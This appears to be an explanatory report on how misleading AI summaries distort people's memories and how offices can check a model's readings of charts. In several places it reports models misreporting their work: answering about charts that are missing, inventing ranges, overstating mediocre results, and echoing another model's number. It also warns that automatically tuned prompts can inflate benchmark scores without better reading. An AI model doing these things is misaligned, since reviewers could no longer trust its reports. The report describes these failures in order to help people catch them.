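Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember of something they saw themselves. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design, which comes from research on eyewitnesses. Participants watched a short animated video in which a red car turns at an intersection with either a stop sign or a yield sign and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later they read a summary of the video, which for some of them named the wrong sign, and then answered 12 two-option questions.

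Of the 331 people who finished, 328 passed the attention checks. Those who had read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one (p < 0.001). If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the 38.8-point gap is roughly 29 to 48 points. Nearly all answers (96.6%) about whether it was day or night in the video were correct, so people had not forgotten the video as a whole.

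The gap does not show how much harm the misleading summary did, because the accurate summary probably helped. Suppose a share a of participants simply gave the summary's answer, and the rest answered from memory and were right with probability m. If the accurate summaries named the correct sign, then

a + (1 − a)m = 0.836 and (1 − a)m = 0.448.

Subtracting gives a = 0.39, so m = 0.73. On this simple account, about four in ten people answered from the summary. Compared with memory alone, a misleading summary lowered accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and an accurate one raised it by about 10.

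In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI model had written the summary and others that a person had. The article reports that the label made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. If about 80 people read a misleading summary under each label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 15 points. A label might therefore help a little, but it did not solve the problem.

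According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading chatbot gave people more false memories in an earlier experiment, but a misleading summary did not produce a statistically significant increase. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, so its result does not really conflict with that of the later experiment.

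The misleading summaries in the newer experiment were also not raw AI output, because Sim, Eiger and Kohno edited AI-written text to name the wrong sign. Of 20 unedited video summaries by ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 19 left out the collision. The experiment therefore shows how a contradiction affects memory, but the models' most striking error was an omission.

The researchers conclude that an AI's mistakes may distort the memories of the people who are supposed to correct them. The participants could not watch the video again and had to rely on memory, so the experiment did not test people who can check the source, as an official can by reopening a report. Having read the report last week is no safeguard, so the checker has to look at the figure again, preferably before reading the model's sentence about it.

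### Skeptical readers and busy ones

Telling people to be skeptical of AI summaries may not help much, because many already are. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants could use both an AI summary and user reviews. Most expressed doubts about the summary and ranked it below the reviews. Yet the summary influenced participants more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it higher, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

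*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) surveyed climate scientists who had written a scientific assessment with an AI assistant. None of them fully trusted the assistant, and 31% did not trust it at all. When asked whether the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. These self-reports are hard to trust, and the percentages would fit 13 respondents, in which case a single answer shifts a result by about 8 percentage points. The scientists added most of the final report's content. They also noticed that the assistant had difficulty combining quantitative ranges from several sources, which matters when it summarizes figures.

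Confidence is also a poor guide to who will check carefully. Shen and LC (2026) had people watch a video of a suspected robbery and write a witness statement with a GPT assistant. With the standard version of the assistant, people who felt they understood the incident more clearly also trusted its output more. The assistant may have served these people better, or its fluent text may have made them feel they understood. In the second case, the people who feel surest of a figure would be the least likely to check it again.

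None of these experiments gave reviewers a chart with a wrong AI reading of it. The closest evidence is still *Critical or Compliant?*, in which people missed errors planted in a model's reasoning and missed omissions most often. A direct test would plant misreadings in half of a set of summaries, show reviewers each summary beside its figure, and count how many of the misreadings they correct.

Time also limits checking. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

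It seems feasible to check figures by hand in the time AI saves, but offices usually want that time for producing more briefings. One of the people who digitized time-series graphs by hand averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds per graph. At that speed, checking 20 figures would take about 74 minutes, and seven saved hours would be enough to check 114.

### The data behind the figure

The best check is to take the number from the spreadsheet behind the figure, if one was published. A person or a model can do this without the risk of misreading an axis, scale or color. In the *PlotGround* test, giving Claude Sonnet 5 the source tables instead of the figures removed about three quarters of its errors.

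*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. It recommends taking experimental results from the raw data rather than from a model's interpretation, because models tend to mistake errors for signals and to be too optimistic about mediocre results.

Data files introduce some errors of their own. Statistical offices revise their figures, so a spreadsheet downloaded in December may not match a chart printed in June. Someone can also pick the wrong column, or a column in different units. Comparing two or three points with the chart catches most of these errors. The file may also lack the caption's explanation of what the error bars represent. The main drawback is having to search for the file, and for many older papers none is available.

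### Converting the chart to a table

When no data file exists, a model can first turn the chart into a table and then write its summary from the table. A person can check the table against the chart row by row, which is much harder to do with a paragraph of prose.

A table also allows simple arithmetic checks. Checking totals catches wrong values much better than wrong labels. Suppose a pie chart shows shares of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. If a model reads the 45 as 54, the shares add up to 109% and the error is obvious. If it swaps the labels of the two middle slices, the shares still add up to 100%, so the total doesn't reveal the error.

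Converting a figure to a table costs very little, but everything written afterward depends on the conversion. In experiments by Tonglet and colleagues, a small model usually got it wrong when an axis was inverted. Tables also hide clusters and trends, so it is better to keep the image beside the table.

### Redrawing the chart

A model can also write code that redraws the chart from its own readings, so that a person or a program can compare the copy with the original. Polak and Morgan used this method for simple published plots. *RealChart2Code* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier, found it less practical for complicated figures.

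Researchers designed 1,016 visualizations from real datasets, most with several panels or combined chart types. In one task, models had to write code to reproduce a chart from its image alone. Other AI models judged each copy, giving it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of eight criteria, such as layout, axes and data, for a maximum of 16. Code that did not run scored zero. ChartMimic is an older and simpler test of the same skill.

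| Model | ChartMimic, out of 100 | Code ran, RealChart2Code | Score, RealChart2Code, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 82.1% | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3 | 87.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.1 | 85.8% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.8 | 71.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.4 | 49.2% | 3.3 |

Even Claude Opus 4.5 produced no copy for about one chart in eight. An office that used these models to check complex figures would often have had no copy to compare with the original, or one so different that the comparison could not show whether the model had read the figure correctly.

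The study did not measure how often redrawing a chart exposes a misreading. Much of the difficulty seems to come from building the chart. All five commercial models scored lower when Zhang and colleagues supplied the raw data as well as the image, though stricter scoring of the data may explain part of the drop. In an office, such failures would mostly cause false alarms, because the copy would look wrong even when the model had read the values correctly.

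Missed errors are more dangerous, and one type can pass a visual comparison. Suppose a chart has a left axis from 0 to 100 and a right axis from 0 to 25, and a line plotted on the right axis ends halfway up. The correct value is 12.5, but a model that uses the left axis reads 50. If it then redraws the line against the left axis, the line still ends halfway up, so the copy matches the original even though the value is four times the correct one. Such errors are common. In *RealChart2Code*, the commercial models failed mainly by getting the chart's structure right but putting a series on the wrong axis or giving it the wrong visual properties. Comparing the axis assignments as text, as well as comparing the pictures, would catch a series on the wrong axis.

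The AI judges that compared the images agreed well with human experts (an average kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), but Zhang and colleagues warn that these judges may miss subtle flaws such as small overlaps. If an axis runs from 0 to 100 over 500 pixels, misreading a value by two units moves its mark by only 10 pixels. A program that overlays the two images and measures the gap detects such an error better than a model asked whether the images look alike.

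In another task, models fixing errors in a chart on a user's instructions often made the requested change but introduced an error in a part that had been correct. The whole chart therefore needs to be checked again after any correction.

### Measuring with code

Cropping the image and measuring it in pixels removed about three quarters of the errors on Chartography, so it is the obvious choice when there is no data file. It takes little beyond extra computing time. An office can make it more reliable by requiring a calibration test, in which the model uses two axis ticks to predict the position of a third.

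Suppose an axis has 1 at pixel 400 and 100 at pixel 100, counting from the top of the image. The label 10 would be at pixel 373 if the axis were linear and at pixel 250 if it were logarithmic. If the printed 10 is at pixel 250, the axis is logarithmic, and a model that had assumed a linear axis can correct this before converting any values. Checking a label's position this way also exposes a misread tick label, such as a 2 read as a 7.

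No amount of measuring helps if the model measures the wrong bar, and code can't supply an illegible label or a missing caption.

### A second model

A second opinion seems very powerful on paper. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of readings. But the errors of two models that find the same figures hard are not independent. If each is wrong with probability p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

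p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

| Outcome, with p = 10% | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% | 90% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the check misses up to five and a half times as many errors as the simple calculation predicts. It may miss somewhat fewer, because two wrong models can give different numbers, which reveals the problem. The middle row can be misleading because, as the correlation rises, the models disagree less often and staff have fewer cases to resolve. The check then appears to be working better even though it catches fewer errors.

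The published tests suggest that models share errors. Half of the models in *PlotGround* gave the same wrong value for one bar, and every model that Surge AI tested missed the same flows in a Sankey diagram. Neither example gives a value for ρ, so an office would have to estimate its own value from figures with known answers.

Checking a value with a different method should help more than checking it with a different company's model. One model could estimate the value by eye while another measures it with code, since a tendency to choose printed tick values would affect only the first. The models also need to work separately, as two people do when they extract data for a review. A second model that sees the first one's number may just confirm it, much as false statements misled the models that Lyu and colleagues tested.

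### Page, panel and interval

A template can require the model to give the page, panel and uncertainty interval with every number. A person can then check each number much faster than in the Home Office's pilot, where the summaries gave no references, though the requirement doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

The interval field should also permit the entries "none shown" and "type not stated", so that the model can fill it in without inventing a range. A precise reference can make a wrong value look credible. If a model reads the control group's line instead of the treated group's, the cited page and panel will still be correct, and only someone who checks the legend will find the mistake.

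### Permission not to answer

Letting a model decline to answer reduces coverage somewhat, because a person has to read whatever it leaves blank. The model may also still answer when it shouldn't. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer about missing charts more than half the time, even under lenient format rules. The benefit depends heavily on the model. In tests by Oamen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that a label was unreadable far more often than GPT-5.2 did.

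An office can find out which kind it has by mixing a few charts with erased labels into its ordinary work. It should also separate the values the model read from those it inferred. Inferred values are right often enough to be useful as leads, but briefings should not present them as values the model read.

### Better scores without retraining

An office that can't retrain a model can still change the instructions and code around it. In *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026), Dubey, Rana and colleagues automated this for three small open models on four chart benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at six wrong answers and edited the program that ran the chart-reading model. Gemini could change the prompt, the hints for each type of question, the permitted length of an answer and the code that tidied the output. After 25 rounds, the researchers kept the version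 that did best on questions set aside for choosing between versions.

Average accuracy on descriptive questions rose from 16.6% to 41.3%, and all 12 combinations of model and benchmark improved. Most of the gain probably came from better answer formatting rather than better chart reading. The benchmarks required an exact match, so "The value is 38%" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "38". Gains were small where a model's answers were already well formatted. For example, SmolVLM2 improved by only 2.3 points on CharXiv.

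Some readings did change. In one example, the starting program gave the highest tick as 58 and the evolved one gave the correct 60. Dubey and colleagues do not count how many gains were of this kind. Their largest gain is also doubtful. They report that Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 0.5% to 55.7% on ChartQA, but the starting program scored 38.3% in a closer analysis of the same model on 128 ChartQA questions. In that analysis, a hand-tuned program scored 56.3% and the evolved one scored 58.6%, a difference of three questions.

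The study is most useful as a warning about an office's own tests. If a new prompt doubles a model's score, the model may still misread as many figures as before and may only have stopped adding percent signs to its answers. Someone should look at the answers before concluding that it misreads half as many figures.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an office draws 60 readings at random, compares each with its figure and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be close to 5%. If the rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in 60 independent readings is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

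p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

If the error rate were above about 4.9%, a sample of 60 readings would contain no errors less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a good approximation of this limit, here 3/60 = 5%. At a rate of 5%, a briefing with 20 readings would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 readings without an error. At 3 minutes 41 seconds per reading, that is about 18 hours of work, compared with less than four hours for 60 readings.

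The calculation gives too low a limit if errors come in groups, as they do when a model picks the wrong axis. If the 60 readings came from 12 figures, and the model reads each figure either entirely right or entirely wrong, the sample provides only as much information as 12 independent readings, and the limit rises to 22%. Checking one reading from each of 60 figures is therefore much more informative than checking five from each of 12.

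It also assumes that the checker never misses an error. If checkers notice only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Checkers may well miss some if they see the model's number before they look at the figure, so they should write down their own reading first.

### A routine for one briefing figure

Suppose a model writes that "households used 3,600 kWh of electricity on average in 2025". The source is a bar chart with error bars in a survey report (page 12, panel B), and the briefing will argue that consumption is now below a target of 3,500 kWh. An official could check the model's statement as follows.

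1. Open the figure before rereading the sentence. Note the unit, where the axis starts, whether it is linear, and a rough value. Here the bar ends a little below the 3,500 tick.
2. Look for the data behind the figure. If there is a spreadsheet, check that two or three of its values match the chart, then use its number.
3. If there is no spreadsheet, have a model measure the bar with code, without showing it the earlier answer. The tick for 3,000 is at pixel 400 and the tick for 4,000 is at pixel 150, so each pixel represents 4 kWh. The tick for 3,500 should be at pixel 275, and it is. The bar ends at pixel 300, which gives 3,000 + 100 × 4 = 3,400. The error bar runs from pixel 340 to pixel 260, or from 3,240 to 3,560.
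4. Compare the readings. The rough estimate and the measurement agree, and 3,600 is on the wrong side of a tick, so the model's original number goes. If the estimate and the measurement had disagreed, a colleague who had seen neither would read the bar.
5. Read the caption for the type of error bar, the sample and the period. If it does not identify the error bars, the briefing has to state this.
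6. Rewrite the sentence with its interval, conditions and location: "In a survey of 900 households, average use in 2025 was about 3,400 kWh (95% interval 3,240 to 3,560; page 12, panel B)."
7. Check the argument as well as the number. The interval includes 3,500, so the survey does not establish that average consumption is below the target, and the briefing can't claim that it does.
8. Record the model, the date, whether it had tools, and the original reading of 3,600. The official has corrected the error, but it still belongs in the office's count.
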